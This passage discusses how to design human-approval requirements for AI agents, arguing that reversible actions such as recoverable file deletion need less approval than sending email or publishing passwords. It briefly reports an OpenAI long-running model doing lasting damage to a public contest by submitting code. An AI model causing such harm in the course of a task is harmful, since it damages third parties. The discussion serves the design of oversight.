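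A short list of actions that need approval will also miss harm that does not look irreversible. OpenAI's long-running model did lasting damage to a public contest by submitting code, which is ordinary for a coding agent.

A company can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days and the agent cannot purge them sooner, it can delete files without waiting for approval, and a person can restore them later. Nobody can take back a sent email or a published password, so those actions would still need approval first.
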